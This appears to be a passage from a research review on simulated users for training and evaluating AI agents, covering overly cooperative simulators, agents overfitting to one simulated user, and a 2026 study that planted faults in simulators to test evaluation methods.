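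Zhou, Sun and colleagues' comparison suggests why the leading models make the agent's task easy. The customers they simulated were too cooperative and gave all the information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, these customers quietly tried something else instead of complaining as people would. Skill in one role, customer or judge, did not carry over to the other. Of the 16 models in the main comparison, Claude 3 Haiku came closest to people's ratings as a judge but talked the least like people as a customer.

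An agent can also overfit to the user it trains with. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model to guide a simulated beginner, played by Gemini 3.7 Flash, through cooking tasks. The share of tasks completed in time rose by 8.9 percentage points on new scenarios with the same user model, and by 3.3 points in a separate test with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the user. Some of what the agent learned may have suited only the first user, although the training was short and the two tests may have differed in other ways.

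Training with a more realistic simulated user seems to help an agent's skills carry over to other users. Agents trained with the *MIMESIS* simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with any of nine other models in that role. Because those nine were also simulators, the result only shows that the skills carry over between models, which is easier than carrying over to people.

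Simulated users are hard to check. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built ten faults into simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal, stopping too early or approving broken work, and then applied four existing sets of tests. Three of these caught five or six of the faults, and the one based on Zhou, Sun and colleagues' measures caught none.

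All four missed a user who favoured one agent and excused its errors, even though this changed the agents' rankings. Some overall scores were higher for users who approved broken work. The researchers' own tests caught all ten faults, but they had designed the tests with those gaps in mind. Of the six simulators they tested, none was best at both ranking agents correctly and behaving like the people it simulated.
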